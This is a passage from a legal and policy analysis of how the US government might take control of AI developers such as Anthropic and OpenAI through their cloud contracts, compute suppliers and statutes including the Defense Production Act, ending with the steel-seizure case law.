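| Event | AWS, June 2026 | Google Cloud, October 2025 |
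|---|---|---|
| The customer transfers the contract | Void without Amazon's written consent | Void without Google's written consent, except for a transfer to an affiliate that accepts the terms |
| The customer comes under new control | No specific rule in the general terms | The customer must give notice within 30 days |
| The provider suspends service immediately | Grounds include security risks, possible legal liability, nonpayment, and a customer that has stopped operating normally | Grounds include threats to the service, suspected unauthorized access, and legal necessity |
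| The provider ends the contract without a reason | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
| The provider ends the contract for legal reasons | Immediately, to comply with the law or "requests of governmental entities" | Immediately, if it reasonably believes that continuing would break the law |

Google Cloud (2026) lists no change to the rules on transfer or new control between October 2025 and June 2026.

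If the government bought a controlling stake in Anthropic or installed new managers, Anthropic would still be the customer, and neither set of terms would require the provider's consent. If it instead transferred Anthropic's business to a new federal agency, the agency would need Amazon's permission to use the contract. Google's terms might allow the transfer without permission, because they define an affiliate as any entity that controls the customer, is controlled by it, or shares an owner with it. Government lawyers could argue that an agency in control of Anthropic qualifies as an affiliate, though a court might disagree.

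A disputed seizure would be much harder to fit into cloud providers' terms of service than an uncontested one. The steel companies sued at once when the government seized their mills in 1952, and an AI company probably would too. Its ousted managers could then tell Amazon to ignore the government's people, and Amazon would have two groups claiming the same account. Amazon's terms let it suspend service if a customer's activity could expose it to liability, and Google's let it do so if it suspects unauthorized access. A cautious provider might freeze the account until a court ruled. Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer avoided this problem because his order covered the mills themselves.

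AWS's terms also require anyone using the service on behalf of the US government to stop immediately if the terms do not meet the government's needs or conflict with federal law. A developer under federal management might well fall under that rule. Amazon already sells cloud services to federal agencies on negotiated terms, so the likely result is a new contract, but Amazon would have to agree to it.

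Providers can also end their contracts, and the 30 days' notice in their standard terms would be far too short for a developer to find hundreds of thousands of chips elsewhere. Anthropic's negotiated contracts may well protect it better, but SpaceX will soon be able to cancel on 90 days' notice.

The standard terms have also moved in the providers' favor. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, found in September that Google had given itself the right to end a contract immediately over a serious breach that Google reasonably considers impossible to fix. According to ConductAtlas, the August version of AWS's agreement still let AWS suspend a customer that has "ceased to operate in the ordinary course". Lawyers could argue about whether a company under federal seizure fits that description.

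### Who pays the bills

A government that inherited a developer's cloud contracts would also need to keep paying the suppliers. Amazon and Google can suspend customers who pay late, and Amazon can keep charging them during the suspension.

Anthropic could probably pay its compute bills itself for the first year or so. Its cash is nearly twice the compute commitments that fall due in the year to September 2027, and it also has revenue as long as its customers stay. The later commitments are much larger, and Anthropic would need continued growth or new investment to meet them.

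jhallard expects a takeover to damage both. In the scenario, public conflict with the government makes investors nervous well before any seizure. Anthropic's valuation falls, raising money gets harder, and its promises to buy compute start to look unaffordable. A failure would hurt the cloud companies that were counting on those payments, so the government guarantees the commitments and demands seats on the board in return. It takes on Anthropic's debts to its suppliers without having seized a chip. jhallard wrote this months before the prospectus showed how much cash Anthropic had, so the crisis might take longer to arrive. The logic still holds for a company whose commitments are several times its cash.

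A developer's contract may also no longer be with the cloud provider that signed it. A loan document reproduced by Boardroom Alpha shows that part of OpenAI's March 2025 contract with CoreWeave now belongs to a co-borrower under a loan agreement, presumably so that lenders can rely on OpenAI's payments. A government that took OpenAI's place and wanted to renegotiate that part of the contract could have to deal with lenders as well as CoreWeave.

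If the seizure is lawful and the government pays the bills, inheriting the developer's cloud contracts could work quite well for keeping existing models running. But the government would get only the rights the developer had, and the developer does not control every copy of its models.

### Other companies that can run the models

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude, Anthropic's family of models, through their own hosted services. To answer requests on its service, Bedrock, Amazon must have the model's weights on machines it operates. Whether Amazon's staff could extract a usable copy depends on how Amazon has secured those machines and what its agreement with Anthropic allows. Either way, Amazon can keep the service running or shut it down without using any of Anthropic's accounts.

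Epoch AI estimates that these services brought in roughly $1 billion in 2025 and used about 10 percent of Anthropic's compute. By the first half of 2026, the three companies' cloud customers accounted for nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic pays for the computing behind the hosted services, so a government in Anthropic's position could at least threaten to stop paying.

OpenAI has less leverage over Microsoft. Before 2026, Microsoft paid for the computing behind its own OpenAI services and gave OpenAI 20 percent of the revenue. Since the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, Microsoft has owed OpenAI none of that revenue.

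Under the April agreement, Microsoft also keeps a license to OpenAI's intellectual property for models and products through 2032. The license is now non-exclusive, which lets OpenAI license the technology to others but does not reduce Microsoft's right to use it. An order modeled on Truman's would leave existing rights in place, including this license.

A government that wanted a copy of OpenAI's models could potentially get one from Microsoft. The announcement leaves open whether Microsoft holds the weights for every model it has licensed, but it must have them for the models it runs for customers. The license is a serious problem for a government that wanted to keep OpenAI's models to itself, because taking over OpenAI would not stop Microsoft from running them. If the license extends to models that OpenAI develops before 2032, as its wording suggests, a government-run OpenAI would have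 to share its new models with Microsoft too.

According to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, an older version of the agreement would have changed the terms of the relationship if OpenAI was found to have reached artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Officials running OpenAI might have used such a finding to limit Microsoft's rights, but the April amendment removed that clause.

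The number of companies involved is likely to grow. OpenAI may now sell its products through any cloud provider, and in February 2026 it chose Amazon as the only outside cloud company to distribute its business platform, Frontier. Gartner analyst Alastair Woolcock told CIO Dive (2026) that deals like these contain "contractual hooks that create leverage without outright ownership". He was talking about competition between companies, but the same contract terms would bind a government that took over one of them.

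### What this would mean for Anthropic

An order that named only Anthropic would leave out the companies that supply its computing. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Trainium chips probably made up more than half of Anthropic's computing fleet, measured by power. About 700,000 of them were at Amazon's Indiana site, and Epoch AI thinks a second Amazon site, in Mississippi, was probably for Anthropic too. Google also supplied TPUs. Anthropic has since begun renting SpaceX's machines, so Amazon's share may now be smaller.

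If Anthropic obeyed an order to stop training, its engineers could halt the jobs on all of these machines without the suppliers' involvement. If Anthropic refused, the government would have to get Amazon, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft and the smaller suppliers to cut it off. If only Amazon shut down the Trainium sites, Anthropic could continue on Google's and SpaceX's machines with the software it already has for those chips.

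A government could get a copy of Anthropic's model weights most easily from Anthropic itself. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are possible alternatives for the models they host. SpaceX looks like a poorer source, even though it owns Colossus 1, because Anthropic presumably protects whatever it stores there with its own accounts and encryption keys.

A government could probably keep Claude running even if one of the three big suppliers withdrew, because managers could move machines from research to serving customers. They would have to do it quickly, and the remaining chips might not suit every model equally well. But Anthropic uses the same fleet for both, so it could reassign machines more easily than a company with separate fleets.

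The first effect would be on training the next model, because managers who had taken machines from research would have fewer left for it. A large training run needs many chips of the same kind working closely together, so losing SpaceX's machines could end a run on Nvidia hardware even if Anthropic had plenty of TPUs. From early 2027, SpaceX could give notice and use the machines for its own models, and an order that named only Anthropic would not prevent this.

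To deny Claude to everyone else, the government would need Amazon, Google and Microsoft to switch off the Claude services they host. Anthropic may have a contractual right to demand that, at least for some models. If it does not, the government would have to approach each cloud company directly, and compelling them would require a legal power separate from the power to seize Anthropic.

### Whether staff matter more than machines

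jhallard would put the cloud providers well down the list of worries, because a government that can seize data centers still cannot compel researchers' effort. In the scenario, Anthropic delivers the version of Claude that the Pentagon ordered, but takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important people resign within a month, and their teams have to reorganize. Customers notice that progress has slowed, and by the end the government controls a company that has lost its place at the frontier.

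Meta is the best real evidence that chips and expensive hires are not enough to match the leading AI developers, though one company's difficulties do not prove a general rule. It hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on enormous pay packages. At the end of 2025 it also owned nearly twice the compute that Anthropic was using, although much of it served other parts of Meta's business. When jhallard wrote in early 2026, Meta had still not caught up.

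Staff matter most if the government wants the developer's next model, and much less if it wants to stop a training run or copy the weights, since a handful of engineers can do either. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas, so a team that stayed loyal but lost its computing suppliers could soon do little research.

That balance may change as developers automate their research. jhallard contrasts a developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one where 15 executives oversee largely automated work. The government has long experience of dealing with executives, so a patient administration might find the second developer much easier to control. But automated researchers are models that run on chips. If they replace people who could resign, the developer will depend less on its staff and more on whoever supplies its computing power.

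In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Schneier and Sanders propose public ownership for another reason, which is that the two companies may never earn enough to satisfy investors. If the companies fail, they would have the government take them over and split them in two. One part would develop models and products under the supervision of Congress, as a national laboratory does research. The other would run the computing as a locally or regionally owned public utility with strictly regulated prices.

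Keeping particular people matters much less in this plan. Schneier and Sanders want to bring researchers' pay into line with the civil service, and say anyone dissatisfied can leave. They can accept losing researchers because they see the best models as nearly interchangeable and free alternatives as only a few months behind. jhallard thinks even a small lead matters in fields such as cyberwarfare. If Schneier and Sanders are right, losing some researchers would do the public little harm, but denying Claude to everyone else would also achieve little, because users could switch to a similar model.

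The split would also be hard to carry out because OpenAI and Anthropic own few data centers to hand over. The new utility would begin mainly with rental contracts and leases. To own the machines, it would have to buy them or get the government to take them. A market collapse might make buying easier, since the cloud companies could be left with expensive chips and too few customers.

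## Which statutes let the government give orders to cloud companies?

To control the computers that OpenAI or Anthropic uses, the government would need legal power over the cloud companies that own them. Several federal statutes let a president give orders to private companies, and a few let him take over their property. Congress wrote most of them with factories, mines and telephone lines in mind, so it isn't obvious that they apply to data centers or cloud services.

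### What the Defense Production Act covers

The broadest of these powers are in Title I of the Defense Production Act, at 50 U.S.C. 4511. The priorities power, which is the basis for rated orders, lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other work and require "acceptance and performance" of them by anyone he finds capable of filling them. The allocation power lets him distribute "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever way he thinks the national defense requires.

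The act's definitions cover almost everything at a data center. Materials include components and products, so chips and servers qualify. Facilities include "all types of buildings, structures, or other improvements to real property" and services relating to their use, but not farms, places of worship or private homes. At Abilene, these definitions would cover both Crusoe's buildings and Oracle's machines. Services include "any effort that is needed for or incidental to" the production or use of critical technology, as well as work for other national defense programs. Renting out computing capacity fits that definition fairly easily.

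The order must also promote the national defense, which under the act includes military and energy programs, homeland security, space, and the protection of critical infrastructure. Computing for the Pentagon clearly qualifies. An order to halt a dangerous training run would probably qualify as homeland security. A plan like Schneier and Sanders's, to take over AI companies because investors have given up on them, would be much harder to justify as national defense.

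Past practice supports applying the act to computing. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, the government regularly uses the priorities power to buy software and information technology services. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers report on their training runs and safety tests, and in the same order he told owners of very large computing clusters to report their locations. That order, since rescinded, used the information-gathering power in Title VII, which is far milder than Title I. The order still makes it harder for a company to argue that the act has nothing to do with AI.

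The priorities power does not cover employment contracts, so the government could use it to get machines but not to keep a developer's researchers at work.

### A rated order for computing capacity

Suppose the Pentagon places a rated order with Amazon for six months' use of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Amazon's data centers are already full of other customers' work. Under Commerce Department regulations, the order carries a priority rating and a delivery date, and Amazon normally has ten or fifteen working days to answer, depending on the rating.

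Amazon can refuse a rated order if the government will not meet Amazon's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for a service Amazon does not perform. Neither ground would help it much here, because Amazon already sells computing to federal agencies. Amazon also could not refuse because it had promised the machines to Anthropic, since a rated order takes precedence over an unrated one, even an earlier one. If Amazon could not meet the delivery date, it would have to offer the earliest date it could.

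Amazon would then decide how to free the machines. It has to disrupt other customers only as much as the rated order requires, so it would probably start with idle capacity and its own internal projects. An order for general computing might therefore never affect Anthropic. To be sure of affecting Anthropic, the government would have to order something specific, such as the Trainium chips in Indiana.

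Even then the government would only be a customer. Amazon would keep possession of the site, move Anthropic's jobs off the machines and give the Pentagon its own accounts. The Pentagon would get many idle chips that few of its engineers know how to program, but it would not get a copy of Claude.

Anthropic might sue Amazon for breach of contract, but another part of the act, 50 U.S.C. 4557, gives Amazon a defense. It protects a company from damages for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court applied this protection to an aircraft maker that delivered airliners late because it put military work first during the Vietnam War. A cloud provider's lawyers would probably advise it to comply and leave the developer to challenge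 the government. The same section bars suppliers from charging more for a rated order than for comparable work.

Refusing an order is riskier because willful disobedience is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for Amazon, but its executives would take the prison term seriously. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

Rated orders can also reach cloud companies indirectly. A company that accepts a rated order must place rated orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to do the work. If the Pentagon placed a rated order for a large amount of work from Claude, and Anthropic lacked the computing to do it, Anthropic would pass the rating on to Amazon, Google or SpaceX. This partly solves the problem of an order that names only the developer. For example, SpaceX could still give Anthropic notice in 2027, but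 if it kept renting machines to outside customers, it would probably have to accept a rated order for the same capacity. The rating covers only what the government's order requires, so it would not secure computing for Anthropic's commercial customers or, in most cases, for training its next model.

### Allocation orders

The allocation power could take the government further. Commerce's regulations provide for three kinds of allocation order:

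- A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that have not arrived yet. Oracle might have to keep a fifth of the Abilene machines free.
- A directive makes a company do something or stop doing it, and can divert a facility from one use to another. The government could tell Google to stop supplying a particular training run.
- An allotment caps how much of something can go to a particular use. It could limit the total computing that providers rent out for training frontier models.

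On paper, the government could use directives to decide which developers get machines, but it has little experience of doing anything like this. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court for the armed forces, who found that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when it rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026) also describes the power as largely untested. The government used it a few times during the pandemic, including in an April 2020 order that kept certain masks and gloves from leaving the country, but none of those uses involved anything as complicated as a shared computing cluster.

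Before using Title I to control the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without serious disruption to the civilian market. The statute requires this finding only for controls on general distribution, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats it as a condition for any use of Title I. A directive about one provider's machines would probably not need the finding, but a national cap on training compute might. Government lawyers could argue that even a cap is exempt, because the restriction applies only to materials and cloud computing is a service.

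### What Title I may not compel

Rozenshtein argued in February 2026, when the Pentagon was threatening to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, that the outcome depends on what the government demands. Its power to demand priority access to an existing product is well established, but it is much less clear that the act can make a company supply something it does not already sell.

Federal agencies including the Department of Homeland Security have taken the position that it can. Baker disagrees, arguing that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant this power. The regulation that lets companies refuse orders for services they do not perform partly supports him, although the Commerce Department can override it. The major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they let the executive branch claim a vast new power, also partly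 supports him.

If the Pentagon demanded Claude without the contract terms that restrict its use, it could argue that it was changing only the terms, not the model. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions are part of what it sells, and that it offers unrestricted Claude to no one. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the Defense Production Act's allocation power slightly favors the government here. If the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude without its safety behavior, the result would look much more like a new product. The government could point out that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, but it would also face a First Amendment claim that training a model is expression.

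Lee and colleagues strengthen Anthropic's side of the retraining argument. They write that the safety behavior comes from the training, so removing it produces a different system rather than the same one with fewer limits.

Cloud companies have a weaker case against most orders because renting out machines is their ordinary business. Their case would be stronger if the government demanded help that no customer can buy, such as copying a developer's weights out of memory or reporting on its training runs. Amazon, for example, could then cite the regulation on services a company does not perform.

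An order for a hosted model falls somewhere in between. Amazon sells access to Claude through Bedrock, so the Pentagon could demand priority there without dealing with Anthropic. If the Pentagon also wanted Amazon to ignore Anthropic's usage terms, Amazon could argue, as Anthropic could, that access without those terms is a new product. Amazon also couldn't simply remove the refusals that Anthropic trained into the model. Title I is therefore much better suited to getting machines than what a developer stores on them.

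### The power to take property that lapsed in 1953

Title I does not give the government possession of the data center. The provider keeps running it, and the government depends on the provider's staff to carry out its orders.

Title II of the original act went further, letting the president requisition equipment, supplies, materials, and the facilities needed to make or operate them. Congress later added a power to condemn land. The president had to show that the need was immediate, that no other source would do, and that he had tried to get the property on fair terms. Truman's lawyers considered this procedure too cumbersome for the steel crisis.

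Title II of the Defense Production Act authorized the president to requisition equipment, which would include a data center's servers, but Congress let it lapse on June 30, 1953. Congress has since renewed other parts of the act many times without reviving Title II. A president who wanted to take possession of Amazon's servers today would need authority from another statute.

Title III of the Defense Production Act, which is still in use, lets the government pay companies to expand production through loans, purchases and subsidies. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion for all purposes under the act in fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. That much money could help the government get some computing capacity of its own, but Title III does not let it force anyone to sell.

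### How long the act will last

The Defense Production Act is in force as of mid-November 2026, but most of it is due to expire on December 11 unless Congress extends it.

The Defense Production Act had been due to expire on September 30. On September 2, President Trump signed a stopgap law that funds the government through December 11 and extends various other programs, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). That announcement does not name the act, but a draft in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the act's expiry to December 11, and The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026) lists defense production among the extended programs.

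Congress is considering two longer renewals. The House Financial Services Committee approved one of them, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), 41 to 0 in April. It would extend the DPA to September 2031 but allow the president to use Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared disaster or a public health emergency. He now needs only to judge that an order would promote the national defense. The change might restrain him less than it seems to, because presidents can declare national emergencies on their own and have often done so.

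The House also passed a defense authorization bill in July, by 216 votes to 212, that would renew the act through 2031, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. The bill has stalled in the Senate, where a vote to begin debate failed, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers in November, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future uncertain. An obvious alternative is another short extension, which Congress has often passed.

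If the act expired, the government could not place new rated orders under Title I. The protection against breach-of-contract claims would remain in force, because Congress exempted the section that provides it from the expiry date.

### Seizing a plant whose owner refuses a defense order

Two other statutes let the president take possession of a company's property, but only if the company has refused or failed to fill an order.

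The Military Selective Service Act, best known for the draft, also lets the president order "articles or materials" for the armed forces from anyone operating "a plant, mine, or other facility" that can produce them. The company must put the order first and fill it on time. If it doesn't, the president can immediately take possession of any of its facilities and have a government agency run them. This provision, now at 50 U.S.C. 3816, dates from 1948, and Justice Clark thought Truman should have used it against the steel companies. It doesn't require a declaration of war and, unlike Title I, has no expiry date.

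"Other facility" could easily describe a data center, but "articles or materials" is harder to apply to cloud computing. A developer that rents computing gets hours of work on someone else's machines, which most people would call a service. Government lawyers might argue that a trained model is an article and that the data center produces it. A 2015 appeals court decision, *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission*, would weaken that argument because it held that "articles" in a trade statute means material things and does not include data sent electronically. That case concerned imports and would not bind a court reading a defense statute, but it interpreted the same word, and Congress was hardly more likely to mean computer files in 1948 than when it wrote the trade statute.

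The provision is also limited to goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. A version of Claude built for military use might qualify if Congress had funded it, but a general right to run the company would not.

Under a statute that punishes refusal, the government can seize facilities only from the company that refused. Suppose the government ordered a military model from Anthropic, and Anthropic said no. If a court accepted that a model is an article, the government might take over whatever facilities Anthropic operates, but Anthropic's refusal would not justify taking Amazon's data centers. The government would have to place an order with Amazon as well. Amazon would probably accept it, and the government would then have no way to take Amazon's machines under that statute.

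The provision applies to whoever operates the facility, so an order to Oracle could reach the Abilene data center even though Oracle rents the buildings. Anthropic's move toward leasing its own chips could also bring it closer to being an operator, but it isn't one yet because its partners run the data centers day to day.

Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, contains a provision for industrial mobilization that descends from a 1916 law. In wartime, or when war is imminent, the president can order necessary products or materials from a person or an "organized manufacturing industry". If the owner refuses, the president can seize any plant that is equipped to manufacture arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or that could readily be converted to do so.

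This wording fits a data center even less well than the 1948 provision does. A data center manufactures nothing in the usual sense, and converting it into a factory would be slow and pointless. The government's best argument would be that computing is now as necessary a supply as ammunition. That is true of modern armies, but it doesn't make a data center a manufacturing plant. The government might meet the wartime condition more easily. The administration has asked Congress for $67 billion for military operations related to the conflict with Iran, and a president could cite renewed fighting there as an actual or imminent war.

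Both provisions are more useful against chipmakers. Nvidia sells physical products, and a supplier that assembles servers in Texas clearly operates a plant. A government that wanted new hardware for its own data centers could order it from such companies and threaten to seize their plants if they refused. It would then have to find buildings and power for the machines.

### Taking over communications facilities

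Section 706 of the Communications Act, 47 U.S.C. 606, lets the government take possession before anyone has refused an order. After proclaiming a state or threat of war, the president can close any "facility or station for wire communication", remove its equipment, or let a government department use or control it. Another part of the section also applies in other national emergencies, but it covers radio stations and certain devices that emit radio signals.

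A president's lawyers could argue that data centers fall within the Communications Act's definition of wire communication, which covers sending signals "of all kinds" by wire, cable or similar connection, along with the equipment and services "incidental to such transmission". They would say that a chatbot's answer is a signal, that the data center sends it, and that everything in the building exists to send it. They could add that the Federal Communications Commission has long claimed some authority over internet services as a form of communication by wire, even when it does not regulate their providers as telephone companies.

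The trouble with this argument is that computing in a data center is hard to call "incidental" to transmission, because the transmission serves the computing. Cables carry a customer's request to the chips and the answer back, but nearly all of the equipment and electricity goes into the computing itself. If being connected to those cables made the chips part of a communications facility, the same would be true of an office with a computer network, and the president could take over almost any business in the country during a threat of war. A court would have good reason to prefer a narrower reading.

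The narrower reading of Section 706 would probably still cover the fiber lines into a data center and the equipment that connects it to outside networks, so the government could cut off everyone who uses the models there. It could not control the chips or read the weights, and a training run at a single site could, in principle, continue without an outside connection. Section 706 therefore looks more useful for blocking public access to a model than for operating one.

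### Emergency powers over foreign interests

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the main legal basis for American sanctions. After declaring a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad, the president can block or "direct and compel" transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest". This wording seems broad enough to let the president control a data center.

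These powers apply only when the threat comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States and the property involves a foreign interest. A dispute between the White House and an American developer over surveillance or autonomous weapons would meet neither condition on its own.

Foreign interests are common in the AI business. Nscale, which is due to supply Anthropic with Nvidia chips, is a British company, an Abu Dhabi fund is a partner in Stargate, and Amazon and Microsoft have many foreign shareholders. But if a foreign shareholder were enough to bring all of a company's property under IEEPA, the act would cover every large listed company in the country. The Supreme Court showed in early 2026 that it would not read the act so broadly, when it struck down the core of the tariffs Trump had imposed under it.

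The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president confiscate property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreign people, organizations or countries that he determines took part. Otherwise he can freeze property or control dealings in it, but the owner keeps title.

The act is better suited to controlling whom cloud companies serve. In January 2021, Trump used it to order rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, and the Commerce Department proposed such rules in 2024. A president could use the same power to stop Amazon or Oracle from renting machines to a Chinese developer, but would have great difficulty using it to make them stop serving Anthropic.

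### Data centers in other countries

American cloud companies and AI developers also have data centers abroad, or plan to. A US government that controlled Google or Amazon at home would still have to deal with the countries where their foreign data centers are located.

The government can easily compel an American parent company, because a court can order its executives to act and punish them if they refuse. The executives can then instruct a foreign subsidiary. Congress used this approach in the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires a provider that receives a valid American warrant to hand over the data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. That law concerns evidence in criminal cases, so it would not entitle the Pentagon to a developer's weights.

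The government would find it harder to order the use of machines in other countries. American courts assume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise, and nothing in Title I of the Defense Production Act clearly extends it overseas. The Pentagon's practice supports this reading. When it needs priority from suppliers in allied countries, it relies on agreements called Security of Supply Arrangements, under which the other government helps get the order moved up. Finland and the United Kingdom each have one. These agreements are non-binding, so an ally that disapproved of a takeover could decline to help.

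A host country can also overrule the parent company. In 1965, the US Treasury ordered the American company Fruehauf to stop its French subsidiary from supplying trailers bound for China. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, and a French court appointed a temporary administrator to run the company and complete the trailer order. In 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, the French government requisitioned the services of Dresser Industries' French subsidiary to make it deliver. In 2025, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, but suspended its order a few weeks later.

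Any of these governments could treat a data center the same way, because the local staff, building permits and electricity supply are under its jurisdiction. It could appoint its own administrator or cut the power. European law also gives providers a reason to resist US orders. The EU's Data Act requires cloud companies to take steps to prevent foreign governments from getting unlawful access to non-personal data held in the EU, which would include model weights. An American cloud company might then face penalties in the EU for obeying a US order and in the US for refusing it.

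The government would have the best chance of getting a copy of the weights, because an obedient parent company could transfer the file before the host country noticed. It could often stop work abroad too, since the parent can close accounts remotely and American export rules apply to advanced chips even after they leave the United States. Running the machines for months against the host country's wishes would be nearly impossible.

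At a White House press conference in November 2026, President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on American companies that keep building data centers abroad, according to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*. He objected in particular to Google's plan to invest $15 billion in Finland, and warned that Chinese interests could gain control of American-owned sites outside the country. He said he had not yet discussed the idea with officials, and TechRadar described it as a threat with no policy behind it so far.

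Congress would have to pass any new tax, especially after the Supreme Court's decision on emergency tariffs. Trump could discourage foreign data centers more quickly through export rules, because the companies need American-designed chips to fill them. Such policies could also affect Meta's and Anthropic's plans to expand in Canada. If the pressure worked, more servers would be in places where American officials and courts could enforce an order directly, whatever the policies' original purpose.

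The statutes compare as follows for a government trying to reach the owners of data centers in the United States:

| Statute | Who receives the order | What the government can compel | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, priorities power, 50 U.S.C. 4511 | Any company able to do the work | Acceptance of a defense order, ahead of other customers | It provides machine time without possession, and may not cover services the company does not sell |
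| Defense Production Act, allocation power, 50 U.S.C. 4511 | Companies that supply or control materials, services or facilities | Reserving capacity, diverting it, or cutting off a use | The government has barely used it since the Korean War |
| Military Selective Service Act, 50 U.S.C. 3816 | The operator of a plant, mine or other facility | Filling an order for the armed forces, with seizure if the operator fails | Computing may not count as "articles or materials" |
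| Industrial mobilization provision of Title 10 | A person or manufacturing industry | Filling a military order, with seizure of the plant on refusal | It requires war or imminent war, and a data center is not a manufacturing plant |
| Communications Act, 47 U.S.C. 606 | The owner of a wire-communication facility | Closure, or government use and control | It requires a state or threat of war, and may cover only a data center's network connections |
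| IEEPA, 50 U.S.C. 1701–1702 | Anyone dealing in property with a foreign interest | Blocking or directing transactions | It requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property |

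## Does reaching the cloud companies weaken a president's claim to act without Congress?

Suppose a president ordered the seizure of Anthropic, relying only on his constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief. After the steel case, he would probably lose in court even if the order named no other company. Adding Amazon, Google and SpaceX would probably make his position worse, but how much worse depends on what he demanded of them. Seizing their data centers would be very hard to defend, but he would have a better chance if he only required them to keep serving Anthropic for a few weeks while Congress decided what to do.

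### Why naming the suppliers could hurt

Truman seized the steel companies whose labor dispute he was trying to end, and they could have ended it by accepting the wage board's recommendations. Amazon has no dispute with the Pentagon over what Claude may be used for, and it could not settle Anthropic's dispute. The president would have to tell a judge that he was taking Amazon's property because of something Anthropic did.

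Whether a cloud supplier is a bystander depends on the emergency. If the danger is a training run on Oracle's machines at Abilene, Oracle owns the equipment creating the danger, even though it has done nothing wrong. In a dispute over contract terms, like the one between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026, the supplier's only connection is that the developer is its customer.

An order that covers suppliers also looks more like regulation of an industry. Justice Black objected that Truman's order read like a statute, because it gave reasons for a policy, set rules and let an official issue more. A takeover of cloud companies would need many more rules, because an official would have to decide which of Amazon's customers lose access to its machines, what Anthropic pays, and how many chips Google may keep for its own models. Since a handful of companies own most of the world's AI compute,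 the official making those choices would be running much of the industry.

Black, though, would have struck down the seizure of even a single mill, because no law authorized it. For a judge who follows Black, seizing Amazon too changes little. It matters more to a judge who follows Justice Jackson, because Jackson's three categories depend on what Congress has said about the kind of property involved.

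Under Jackson's test, the suppliers are the weakest part of the president's case. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Truman had bypassed the procedures that Congress provided. Justice Harold Burton likewise wrote that Congress had given the president at least two procedures for such an emergency. Congress has said very little about seizing an AI model, so a president could argue that seizing Anthropic alone belongs in the second category, where Congress is silent.

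A president could not easily say the same about computing capacity, because the Defense Production Act's priorities and allocation powers probably cover it. If he ignored those powers and sent officials into Amazon's data centers, he would be repeating Truman's mistake. A court could then put his action against the developer in the second category and his action against its suppliers in the third, even though one order covered both.

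Congress also let the act's requisition power lapse in 1953. The companies would call that a decision to withhold the power, and the government would answer that Congress was not thinking about data centers when it let a Korean War measure expire. The steel case had stronger evidence that Congress had withheld the power. In his concurrence in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Felix Frankfurter described a 1947 House vote that defeated a plant-seizure amendment by more than three to one. Congress has held no comparable vote on data centers. But Frankfurter also counted at least 16 times since 1916 that Congress had authorized seizures of production, transport, communications or storage facilities, always with limits. This history makes it hard to argue that Congress leaves the subject to presidents.

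Justice Douglas also required a statute because the government must pay for what it takes, and only Congress can raise the money. He concluded that only Congress can authorize a seizure or ratify one afterward. No other justice adopted this as a separate ground, but the argument is stronger against an order that also covers data centers worth many billions of dollars.

### The argument that control of the developer includes the means

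The government's lawyers would start by pointing out that if the order covers only Anthropic, Amazon can suspend the account and Anthropic's models will stop running on Amazon's machines. A judge who already accepts that the emergency justifies taking control of Anthropic may not want to deny the president the means to make that control work. Justice Clark's concurrence in the steel case gives this argument some support, because he thought that where Congress has laid down no procedure, the president's own power depends on how grave the situation is.

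A president who needs further means to use his powers is supposed to get them from Congress. The Constitution gives Congress the power to make all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its own powers and those of every other federal officer, including the president. Justice Black quoted this clause in ruling against Truman. Justice Jackson wrote more directly in his concurrence that a commander in chief may not, without support in law, seize property because it is "important or even essential" to the armed forces.

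The argument from means also has no obvious stopping point. Amazon's chips need electricity, so the president would need the power company, and the power company may need a gas pipeline. The steel mills similarly depended on coal mines and railroads, but Truman did not seize those to keep the mills running. A court would want to know why the president's power covered the data center but not everything it uses.

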